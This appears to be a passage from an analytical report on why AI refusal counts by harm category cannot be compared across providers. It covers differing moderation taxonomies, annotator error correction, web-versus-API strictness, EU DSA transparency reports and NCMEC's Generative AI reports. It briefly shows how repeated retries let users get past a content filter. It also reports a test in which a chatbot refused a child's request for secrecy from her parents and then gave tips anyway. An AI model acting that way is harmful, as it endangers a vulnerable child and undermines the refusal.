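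*Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) treats most diagnoses as "open concepts", which have fuzzy boundaries, an unclear inner nature and a list of indicators that can always grow. The criteria for schizophrenia, for example, are indicators of the disorder, and it's a mistake to treat them as the disorder itself.

*Does method matter?* compared a structured interview, which uses set questions, with a comprehensive assessment over several interviews for diagnosing 55 patients on their first admission to a psychiatric hospital. The kappa between the two methods was only 0.21. Some patients may have changed before the structured interview, which took place 41 days after admission on average, and the comprehensive assessment can also be wrong. But two people using the structured interview could have agreed closely with each other without revealing the discrepancy between the methods.

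How much this objection matters for refusals depends on what a category is supposed to mean. Psychiatrists hope that a diagnosis identifies a condition that exists independently of the manual, and they can test this by looking at how the illness develops, whether it runs in families and which treatments work. A refused request has no later course to observe. If a provider defines a category as "the prompt names a living artist on this list", the count measures exactly what the definition states. The objection applies again if the provider presents that count as a measure of harm to artists.

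### Using the lessons for refusals

Giving borderline cases their own category did not produce agreement when Regier and colleagues tested it. The proposed "mixed anxiety-depressive disorder" was meant for patients who fell between anxiety and depression. Its kappa was −0.004 in adults, so two clinicians agreed about it no more often than chance would predict. The new category replaced one doubtful boundary with two, because clinicians had to distinguish the mixed disorder from both depression and anxiety. A provider that added a category for "partly sexual, partly likeness" requests might well have the same problem.

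Another option is to rank the categories. Under DSM-III, a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression took precedence over generalised anxiety or PTSD, so a patient often got one label instead of several. Later editions removed some of these rules because a survey had shown that the rules discarded a lot of useful clinical information. ICD-10 also has a hierarchy, but the doctors in the study by Boberg and colleagues didn't apply it consistently. For refusals, it would probably be better for annotators to mark every category that fits and for software to apply the ranking afterwards. The provider could then publish a single-label count without relying on annotators to remember the ranking, and anyone who preferred a different ranking could recompute the count.

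A codebook that works at one company may not work at the next. Clinicians using the same criteria for mild neurocognitive disorder reached a kappa of 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA, so a trial at the Mayo Clinic alone would have made the criteria look reliable.

Psychiatric patients can change between interviews. Someone may sleep better, start a drug or mention something that was too embarrassing the first time, so two clinicians could disagree and both be right about what they saw. A stored prompt stays the same, so changes in the prompt can't explain disagreements between annotators. A provider therefore shouldn't cite the kappa of 0.28 for depression to excuse a similar figure for its own labels. Diagnoses that clinicians make from the same recordings or written cases are a fairer comparison.

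A clinician who isn't sure whether a patient's low mood has lasted two weeks can also ask, and can see the patient again next month. Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, whose criteria influenced DSM-III, had an "undiagnosed" category for people whose symptoms didn't yet point clearly to one disorder. Someone labelling the refused pin-up poster can't ask the user whether the friend agreed to it, and more detailed criteria won't provide the answer. An "undetermined" label would at least separate such requests from the miscellaneous ones that providers file under "Other".

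## Why the same label means different things at different providers

AI providers each write their own list of harm categories, whereas American psychiatrists who disagreed about a patient had read the same manual. Two providers can therefore follow their own definitions perfectly and still count different things under the same name.

### Three insults and five definitions

OpenAI's moderation guide limits hate to abuse based on eight characteristics: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. It classes abuse of any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, which describes the company's Azure moderation service, includes harassment and bullying under "Hate and Fairness", along with attacks on someone's appearance or body size, and has no separate category for harassment.

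*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compares the published definitions of 17 taxonomies. Google's Gemini safety filters define harassment as negative comments about identity or protected attributes, and hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". Most other providers would swap those two names, as would ShieldGemma, Google's own guard model.

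The hate category in Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, covers only responses that demean people for their "sensitive, personal characteristics", and the model has no category for ordinary insults. The line between hate and insults can also depend on local law. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a test set for Singapore that takes its protected groups from the country's constitution and employment guidelines. These documents cover age and marital status but not sexuality, so RabakBench classifies abuse of gay people as an insult rather than hate.

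A literal reading of the five definitions gives roughly these labels:

| Refused request | OpenAI | Azure | Gemini filters | Llama Guard | RabakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poem calling all lawyers parasites | Harassment | Possibly hate | Hate speech | Probably none | Insults |
| A cruel joke about a colleague's weight | Harassment | Hate | Hate speech | Hate or none | Insults |
| A slur against gay people in general | Hate | Hate | Harassment, perhaps also hate speech | Hate | Insults |

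Definitions of sexual content also vary. OpenAI's category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education. Llama Guard's category covers erotica. Microsoft's definition extends to language about anatomy and romantic relationships, although a severity score from 0 to 7 separates mild content from extreme content.

A provider that uses Azure's scores has to decide the lowest score it will count as hate. In Microsoft's examples for hate, "I hate cats" scores 0, "I hate you" scores 2 and a statement that everyone in some identity group is ugly scores 4. Level 2 also includes positive statements about identity groups, so a provider that counts everything from 2 upwards will include some of these in its hate total. Microsoft also offers a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels. On that scale, "I hate you" gets the same score as a complaint that a whole group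 is aggressive, so a provider can't tell the two apart from their scores.

Some categories needed to log refusals are missing from OpenAI's list of thirteen. None is about copying an artist or specifically about consent to an intimate picture, so the refused pin-up poster could only be labeled "sexual" or left unlabeled.

### Translating one taxonomy into another

An obvious remedy is a crosswalk, a table that translates the categories of one taxonomy into those of another. To test 13 moderation systems on the same texts, Chua and colleagues matched each system's categories to their own six: hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct. Some of the categories did not match neatly.

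| System and category | Match in RabakBench |
|---|---|
| Azure: hate | Hate or insults |
| OpenAI: threatening hate | Severe hate and violence |
| OpenAI: sexual content about minors | Sexual |
| Llama Guard: child sexual exploitation | Sexual and illegal misconduct |
| Qwen3Guard (a guard model): unethical acts | Milder hate, insults and milder misconduct |
| Perspective: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity | Insults |
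| Llama Guard: privacy, intellectual property, elections, specialised advice | None |

Suppose a provider using Azure's categories reports 1,000 hate refusals, and a provider using OpenAI's reports 600 for hate and 400 for harassment. Both could have refused the same requests, but the crosswalk can't confirm this because the first provider's 1,000 might include any number of plain insults. A reader could compare the sum of the second provider's two figures with the first provider's total, but that comparison would no longer show anything about hate in particular. The sum would also be too high if some requests got both labels.

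Matching categories by name would be worse. Chua and colleagues map the "harassment" category of Model Armor, a Google Cloud filter, to insults. In Gemini's safety filters, however, the harassment category covers attacks on protected groups and the hate category covers rude remarks, so matching by name would label the attacks as insults and the remarks as hate.

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a moderation model for Singapore, extends the crosswalk to public test sets. Sixteen of the 45 categories in one test set, SORRY-Bench, have no counterpart among the six categories, including fake news, medical advice and intellectual property. In another, BeaverTails, "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" maps to insults, the category for discrimination and stereotypes maps to hate, and child abuse maps to misconduct. Content about the sexual abuse of a child can therefore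 be classed as sexual content, misconduct or both, depending on which taxonomy it came from.

These choices affect the results. Tan and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. On RabakBench's insults, OpenAI's service scored 50.5 and Llama Guard 4 scored 3.0. The low score probably understates how well Llama Guard recognises insults, because its closest category was defamation. That category requires a claim that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, so it doesn't cover an insult like "you're so dumb".

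Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is imprecise. For their main results, they check only whether a system flagged a text under any of the matched categories. That's a sensible way to test filters, but it doesn't show which category the system flagged, which is the information that refusal statistics by category are meant to provide.

### Whose words the label describes

Definitions also differ in whether they describe the user's request or the model's reply. Egal and Taskin coded all 174 categories in their 17 taxonomies and found that 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the system's effect on the user. The other 30 were too vague to code, mostly because WildGuard and one child-safety benchmark include category names without definitions.

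The count of 104 output categories is probably too high. Egal and Taskin code nearly all of OpenAI's categories as output, but the definitions say "content", and developers can also run the classifier on what users write. ShieldGemma's categories are also coded as output, but their definitions begin with what "the prompt shall not contain or seek". Llama Guard's categories apply more clearly to output, since all fourteen definitions start with "Responses that".

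A definition that describes harmful responses can't literally apply to a refusal, because the harmful response doesn't exist. The annotator has to imagine the reply the system would have given. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the annotator has to guess the user's motive instead, because all 14 rules concern what the user is trying to do.

Providers differ most clearly on self-harm. OpenAI has a category for people who say they are hurting themselves or intend to, while Llama Guard's category covers only responses that encourage self-harm. A system's refusal to keep talking to someone in distress therefore has a label in OpenAI's taxonomy but not in Llama Guard's.

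Egal and Taskin focused mainly on children who mention that someone else is hurting them, which no category in their sample covers. In one test, a simulated child told six chatbots that a friend's father pulled her hair, then asked how to keep their conversations private from her parents. All six refused to help with the secrecy, though one then gave tips anyway. An annotator labeling those refusals might choose Azure's sexual category because it mentions child abuse, which would group the child's question with requests from abusers.

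### The policies behind the refusals

A company's policy influences which requests its system refuses before anyone labels the refusals. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies of 14 generative AI tools from US companies. The tools broadly agreed, with 13 prohibiting content in all four of the paper's groups: harmful, misleading, violating someone's rights, and unsuitable for a general audience.

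The details were much harder to compare. The rules were scattered over 44 web pages, and only CivitAI gathered its rules about forbidden content in one place. Thirteen tools had rules specifically about output and ten about input, but many policies used "content" to cover both. Often the same restriction covered what users type, what the tool makes and what users later do with it. A company can't refuse what users do later, so policy breaches and refusals can't be counted as the same thing.

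Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal without going to court, and most of those appeals concerned suspended accounts. Successful appeals reveal mistaken refusals. Without them, a harmless request that a filter mislabeled as hate probably stays in the hate count.

Gao and colleagues collected these policies in late 2024, so individual rules have probably changed. They resolved their coding disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate intercoder agreement.

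### When annotators make different mistakes

Suppose two providers do adopt one definition of hate. Each refuses 10,000 requests, of which 500 (5%) are truly hateful.

Provider A's annotators have a sensitivity of 0.90, so they correctly label 450 of the 500 hateful requests. Their specificity is 0.99, so they wrongly label 1% of the other 9,500 requests, or 95, as hateful. Provider A reports 545 hate refusals, or 5.45% of the 10,000 requests.

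Provider B's annotators have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. They find 350 of the hateful requests and wrongly label 475 others as hateful, so B reports 825, or 8.25%. More than half of those labels are wrong. B reports about 50% more hate than A even though its annotators are worse at recognising it.

Write p for the true share, r for the reported share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Then

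r = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For A, this is (0.0545 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0445 / 0.89 = 5%. For B, it is (0.0825 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0325 / 0.65 = 5%. The calculation removes the difference between the providers without correcting any individual labels.

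The correction needs accurate error rates, and for a rare category it is very sensitive to specificity. If B assumed a specificity of 0.97, the formula would give 7.8%, while assuming 0.93 would give 2.0%. B could easily be wrong by that much, because by checking 500 non-hateful refusals it could estimate a specificity of 0.95 only to within about two percentage points. An error in sensitivity matters less here, since assuming 0.80 when the truth is 0.70 gives 4.3%.

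The formula can also fail. If B reported 4%, the estimate would be −1.5%, because B's annotators should produce nearly 5% from false alarms alone. If annotators label at random, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. Labels that are only slightly better than random make the estimate very unstable.

Error rates from a public test are unlikely to apply to a refusal log. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and language models on the same items, and the best detected 93% to 96% of the harmful ones. But the test left out borderline items, which are probably common among refusals, and its harmless items were plainly harmless. Most of the non-hateful requests in a refusal log are sexual, violent or otherwise suspicious, and an annotator is much more likely to mistake one of those for hate than a plainly harmless one.

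The rates also change when the users change. Chua and colleagues translated their texts from Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard's F1 score was 79 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil, which means it caught only about 1% of the unsafe Tamil texts. If a provider used WildGuard and gained many Tamil speakers, its average sensitivity would fall, and a correction based on last year's rates would be too low. Specificity varies too. Singlish speakers say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) to express frustration, and most of the systems flagged it as self-harm.

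Correcting for labeling errors takes more error rates as the number of categories grows. For single-label coding with eleven categories, as in Kamimura's draft format, a full correction needs the rate at which each category is mistaken for each of the others, or 110 rates. Measuring those rates requires a set of correct labels. If two providers each use their own codebook to decide which labels are correct, the formula will accurately recover a different quantity for each.

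### More refusals without more safety

ChatGPT refused over 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before election day in 2024, according to Gao and colleagues. The figure doesn't show how many such requests succeeded, how many people made them or how many of the requests were harmless.

Four hypothetical providers label every hateful request correctly and make labelling mistakes only on harmless requests that a filter refused as hate.

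| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask for something hateful | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who get it | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals of hateful requests | 900 | 2,000 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Harmless requests refused as hate | 100 | 0 | 1,100 | 200 |
| Reported hate refusals | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Providers B, C and D each report twice as many hate refusals as A. B is less safe because half of the people who want hateful content get it, compared with a tenth at A. C stops the same amount of hate as A but also refuses 1,100 harmless requests. D differs from A only in that everyone who gets a refusal sends the same request once more and is refused again, which doubles the count.

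Retries can also do real damage by letting more people get past a filter. Suppose a filter stops 90% of hateful requests and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. If 1,000 people each try up to five times, stopping once they succeed, they will generate about 3,700 refusals and about 410 people will get through. If everyone gave up after one attempt, there would be about 900 refusals and 100 people would get through. Some products encourage retries. Gao and colleagues quote the help page of DreamStudio, an image generator, which tells users who are unhappy with a blurred picture that they can try again with a different prompt.

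A provider's count of refusals can fall when the provider becomes safer. Suppose A starts blocking known abusive accounts before their requests reach the logging system. This stops 600 of the 1,000 hateful requests. The filter receives the remaining 400 and refuses 360, so 40 hateful requests succeed instead of 100. A's reported refusals of hateful requests drop from 900 to 360.

Dividing hate refusals by the number of requests helps adjust for a provider's size, but the resulting rate depends on its mix of products. A chatbot with 1 million requests and 2,000 hate refusals has a rate of 0.2%. If the company also counts the 9 million requests to its coding assistant, where hardly anyone asks for hateful content, the rate falls to about 0.02%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Dividing by all refusals instead makes the result depend on the provider's other rules. For example, a new rule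 against imitating artists would add refusals and so lower the share for hate.

The most informative denominator for safety would be the number of hateful requests the provider received, including those it fulfilled. A refusal log doesn't contain that number, so the provider would have to search the requests it fulfilled for hateful ones that its filters missed, and the annotators doing this would also make mistakes.

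### One provider, two products

A provider's figure might cover its website, its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model) or both. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether the version matters. In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to the web and API versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. Judges then decided which reply in each pair was more moderated. A warning or an indirect answer could count as moderation, so the study did not measure refusal rates.

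| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated / API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated / API more moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers, together | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Every row supports the researchers' conclusion that the web versions are consistently stricter, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The human judges saw a difference in only ten pairs for Gemini and four for ChatGPT, and their splits of 6 to 4 and 3 to 1 could easily happen by chance, as could GPT-4o's. Claude's verdicts are lopsided enough to rule out chance, but its agreement with the human judges (kappa) was 0.24 for Gemini and 0.04 for ChatGPT, so it was evidently reacting to something they didn't count as moderation.

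A separate classifier judged each reply in isolation and marked 82% of the web replies and 58% of the API replies as moderated. The whole gap comes from ChatGPT, with 86% on the web and 26% through the API. Gemini's gap ran the other way, with 78% on the web and 89% through the API. The study also collected only one reply per statement and version, and a model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

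The study gives fairly good evidence that the web and API versions of a chatbot aren't interchangeable. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long on the web as through the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the web, which suggests that the companies configure the two versions differently. Which version is stricter, if either is, may depend on the product.

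## What happened when companies reported under shared categories

Two schemes already make many companies report under the same headings. Since July 2025, online services in the European Union have had to sort their content moderation into one list of categories. In the United States, companies report child sexual abuse to a national tipline on a standard form, which has a checkbox for generative AI. Neither scheme was designed to count refusals, but AI companies now report under both.

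### The EU's categories and keywords

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires platforms to report their moderation in two ways. When a platform removes or restricts something a user posted, it must write a "statement of reasons", which the European Commission publishes in its Transparency Database. Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals for each reporting period. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, earlier reports varied widely in format and categories.

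*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template with 17 main categories. Fourteen name a kind of content, such as "Violence", "Self-harm" and "Illegal or harmful speech". Another covers all other breaches of a company's terms, including nudity. The other two cover government orders and user complaints that don't specify what is wrong. The template also has 82 sub-categories, each with a keyword such as KEYWORD_HATE_SPEECH.

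This is single-label coding, so if several main categories fit, the company must choose the one that best covers its grounds for acting. A specific category takes precedence over a general one. In the Commission's example, a post that incites violence against women goes under incitement against women instead of hate speech. Companies can't add main categories, but they can add sub-categories if they describe them.

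This list has rules for choosing between categories, which makes it a proper taxonomy, unlike Kamimura's draft list for refusals. But its descriptions are nearly as short as Kamimura's. A post that incites hatred against a religious group could be "hate speech", under the main category for illegal or harmful speech, or "cyber incitement to hatred or violence", under cyber violence. Neither label is obviously more specific, so two careful companies could report the same post under different main categories.

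Refused requests would fit the list badly. It has four sub-categories for non-consensual material about adults, divided by whether the material is a deepfake and whether the victim is a woman. All four concern sharing, but a refused request produces nothing to share. Style mimicry has no sub-category, and the closest is copyright infringement. Imitating a style usually isn't an infringement, so a provider would have to add its own row.

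Companies may also change what a sub-category covers. The Commission's instructions count doxing (publishing someone's private details) as cyber harassment, but a company may report it separately if it declares that its harassment figure leaves doxing out. In the Commission's worked example, a company that does this reports three cases of harassment and seven of doxing. A company that kept them together would report ten cases of harassment for the same posts. Software that compares only the harassment rows will therefore show a difference even though the posts are the same, while a person who reads the notes can correct for this by adding the two figures.

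The template's rule for zeros and blanks would suit refusals well. A company enters 0 if something could have happened but didn't, and leaves the field blank if it couldn't have happened. A provider that allows style mimicry would therefore leave that row blank instead of reporting a misleading zero.

### Two counts of the same decisions

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU published their first reports in the new format in February 2026. A few days later, the European Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now "easily compare" the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The Commission had also matched the database's categories to the template's so that outsiders could check the reports against the database.

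Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this check for eight platforms. They compared the 630 million statements of reasons that the platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' reports for the same six months. The table shows the two counts, which should match, of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for violations of their terms.

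| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's report (millions) | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | About 180 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 0.99 |
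| X | None | 20.87 | – |

YouTube's counts for advertisements in its report and in the database differ by less than 2%, so the company can evidently produce matching figures. For user content, however, its report has about 180 times as many actions as the database. The platform with the most actions is Facebook in the database but TikTok in the reports, where it has about 74 million more than second-place Pinterest.

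Filing errors and delays would explain only a small part of these gaps. Snapchat might have filed many of its own decisions as responses to complaints, since the database has 1.76 million actions that followed users' notices and Snapchat's report has only 2,961. But reclassifying all of those as Snapchat's own decisions would still leave 2.45 million actions in the database, compared with 19.79 million in its report. TikTok sent its statements a median of 17.6 days after each decision, so some December decisions will have missed the cut-off. But that delay is about a tenth of the six-month period, and about 35% of the actions in TikTok's report are missing from the database. Late statements about June decisions would also have offset some of the loss.

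Trujillo and colleagues suspect that each company uses different workflows to produce its database entries and its reports. The difference is clearest at X, which they rated 1.00 for the database and 4.67 for its reports on a scale from 1 to 5. These scores involve some judgement, but the database has clear problems. X labelled nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements as being about "synthetic media", while TikTok never used that label, so anyone using the database to count AI-generated content would find a great deal at X and none at TikTok.

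Companies must also publish the error rates of their automated systems, which could in principle help readers correct the totals. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 but a recall (also called sensitivity) of only 0.52, which is possible because violations are so rare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for advertisements. A recall of 0.0015 would mean that YouTube's system catches fewer than two in a thousand violations in user content, so the company probably calculated recall in an unusual way.

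The user numbers a reader might divide by are doubtful too. YouTube's figures imply 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google, which owns YouTube, attributes the high figure to a lack of guidance from the Commission and the difficulty of recognising the same person on several devices. But Google wrote that user numbers shouldn't generally exceed the number of residents and businesses combined, which would be about 26.5 million.

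The Commission was right that matching categories would expose mismatches, because nobody could have made this comparison by computer when every company used its own format. But its claim that people can now easily compare platforms looks premature.

The study by Trujillo and colleagues compares totals rather than labels on individual posts, so it can't show whether two platforms would put the same post in the same category. Outsiders can't test this with the database either, because its records describe each decision without identifying the post. Kamimura's proposed refusal log would have the same limitation because it replaces the prompt with a hash.

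### Illegal, or against the terms

The template has one sheet for content that a company restricted because it was illegal and another for content that broke the company's terms. A lot of content is both, and platforms have differed in which sheet they use for it.

Facebook and Instagram are the main platforms that report removing illegal content on their own initiative. When content breaks both the law and their policies, LinkedIn and Pinterest report it as a violation of their terms. Snapchat and TikTok attribute all such decisions to their terms, although TikTok still sent the database over a hundred statements about illegal content. X wrote that it takes no action on its own initiative on the grounds that content is illegal. The database has a field for marking content that was illegal as well as against the terms, but only Snapchat used it systematically, for 28.9% of these actions.

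According to its transparency report for 2024, OpenAI first checks whether content breaks its own terms and policies, and considers the law only if the content passes and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. All the moderation it did on its own initiative that year was therefore based on its terms. This approach is sensible because a moderator can apply a company's policy without knowing the criminal law of 27 countries.

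The figures for illegal content are nearly useless for comparison because platforms can check a post against the law or their own terms first. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 posts that are both illegal hate speech and against their rules. The platform that checks the law first reports 1,000 illegal posts, while the one that checks its terms first reports none. Adding each platform's counts for illegal content and terms violations would remove this difference, but the total would also include lawful posts removed under stricter terms.

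### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Smaller services report once a year. In 2025 they had to use the template only for data from July onwards, so 2026 will be their first full year under it.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers January to December 2025 and five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, a catalogue of customised chatbots called GPTs, a forum for developers and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of its chatbot service Claude.ai that fall under the Act. If the two companies took the same number of actions each month, OpenAI's total would be 50% higher because its report covers 12 months instead of eight.

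The template requires companies to count a user's complaint under the category that the user alleged. OpenAI explains that it sometimes finds a different violation, or none. For example, if users report 100 items as hate speech and OpenAI decides that 40 are hate speech, 35 are harassment and 25 are harmless, the complaints sheet will still show 100 under hate speech. The annotators for that sheet are in effect members of the public who have never seen a codebook. On the sheets for OpenAI's own decisions, the same keyword reflects OpenAI's judgement, so the complaint counts shouldn't be added to the decision counts or compared with them.

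A single item can also produce several actions. If OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. A company that only removes the content counts one, so it would appear to find half as much hate speech even if it found the same amount. The Commission's rule against double counting doesn't prevent this, because it applies to categories, not actions.

OpenAI also records warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so its suspension figures include some users who received only a warning and did not lose access. It calculates the typical response time for a category as the median of the sub-categories' medians, so a sub-category with two complaints counts as much as one with two thousand. OpenAI discloses all of this and warns that the data "may not be directly comparable across services or reporting periods".

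Anthropic is blunter about the template, calling its format "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". It provided data where this was applicable and reasonably practicable. Its figures include both results from its own detection systems and web addresses that its search provider blocks at Anthropic's direction. Blocked links are reasonable to count, but blocking a link has little in common with deciding whether to answer a user.

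### Refusals have no column

The template has columns for removing, hiding, demoting, labelling or age-restricting content, for stopping payments, and for suspending or ending a service or an account. None of these describes a refusal, because when a chatbot declines to write something, the company has no published content to remove and the user normally keeps the account.

A company could perhaps enter refusals under "Visibility restriction: Other", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing this. OpenAI's report for 2024 lists the actions it may take, such as closing an account, disabling the link to a shared conversation, blocking a search result and removing a GPT from its store, but the list doesn't include refusing a request. Anthropic treats the protections trained into its models as outside the DSA's scope. Refusals therefore seem to be missing from both companies' EU figures,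 and a company could report zero actions against hate speech even if its model had refused many hateful requests.

The transparency pages that OpenAI and Anthropic publish voluntarily don't include the number of refusals, either in total or by harm category. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government requests and child-safety reports. Anthropic reports on its page that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

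OpenAI will soon have to disclose more about ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Euronews (2025) had reported that ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks from illegal content and its risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights. It must also publish transparency reports every six months instead of every year, with the first due by the end of February 2027, and undergo an independent audit at least once a year.

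More frequent reports won't reveal refusals while the template has no field for them. The duty to give approved researchers access to internal data may be more useful, since a refusal log could plausibly help them study these risks. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and it isn't clear how far the duties extend to requests unrelated to search. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* links the risk assessment to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, but the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* notes that the Commission can also investigate systems related to the designated service.

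### The "Generative AI" checkbox

American companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. Its CyberTipline reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

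The public first heard about the jump in July 2025, when the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 such reports in six months. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper corrected the story a day later to say the figure also included attempts to create such material. The press release for a Senate bill nevertheless cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

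About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had been scanning outside material it planned to use for training AI models against a database of known abuse images (reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026). According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had used the checkbox for material it found while building an AI model, but the public thought the checkbox meant that an AI model had made the material.

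Riana Pfefferkorn had already interviewed AI companies and NCMEC about these reports for a study with colleagues at Stanford. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that, according to the technical documentation, the label is for a file whose content "is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". In practice, companies used it for at least four things: new AI-generated images, known abuse images in training data, written requests for such images, and attempts to upload a known image as part of a prompt. A company could specify which it meant in a text box, but one that files hundreds of thousands of reports automatically may well leave the box empty.

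Pfefferkorn mainly criticised the form, and wanted one on which companies could state exactly what part AI had played. NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for about a year, because the researchers had discussed it with NCMEC in February 2025, yet it published the total without a breakdown. This gave lawmakers a false idea of the problem and made Amazon's models look unusually prone to producing abuse images.

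NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to make its reporting system more detailed, but added that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so the usefulness of even an excellent form depends on what they enter. Amazon's reports hadn't contained the file in question or even its hash. Amazon explained in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that tools for scanning training data can't provide as much detail as tools for monitoring customers.

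A "found in training data" option would have prevented most of the confusion, and Amazon's software could easily have selected it on every report. But NCMEC is right that more options don't help if companies leave them blank. After NCMEC sorted the remaining reports from 2025, more than 133,000 still lacked enough information to tell how anyone had used AI.

### Mostly false alarms

Even the label "known abuse images in training data" was wrong for nearly all of Amazon's reports. The company had set its scanner to flag any possible match so as not to miss real cases. Amazon later told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that, according to a human review, only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items it had reported in 2025 were abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

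The scanner may still have been accurate in the ordinary sense. In its own report for 2025, Amazon wrote that it had scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, about 0.05% of them were false positives, so the specificity was about 99.95%. The false positives still far outnumbered the real cases because real cases were so rare. Amazon says it has improved the scanner in 2026 and now includes more useful information in its reports.

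Readers have had three explanations of the same million reports: newly generated abuse images, old abuse images that Amazon found in training data, and mostly harmless files. The number of reports barely changed. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still includes Amazon's reports in its total of 1.5 million, although it describes them separately.

Companies other than Amazon filed about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025. That is six times the 2024 total, but the 2024 total may include some or all of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year. If Amazon ticked the box on all of them, the other companies' reports grew about elevenfold. So AI-related reports probably increased a lot even without Amazon, though some of the increase may come from companies starting to look for such cases or to tick the box.

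The correction may therefore have gone too far. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that the volume of reports was very low. NCMEC's later figures don't show whether the material increased, but they make "very low" hard to defend.

### Five categories in place of one

NCMEC has since divided the reports that didn't come from Amazon into five categories, plus a group that it couldn't classify:

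| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no written prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
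| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | Over 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, or about 1.43 million with Amazon's 1.1 million. That leaves roughly 70,000 of the 1.5 million reports outside any group, although rounding may explain part of the gap.

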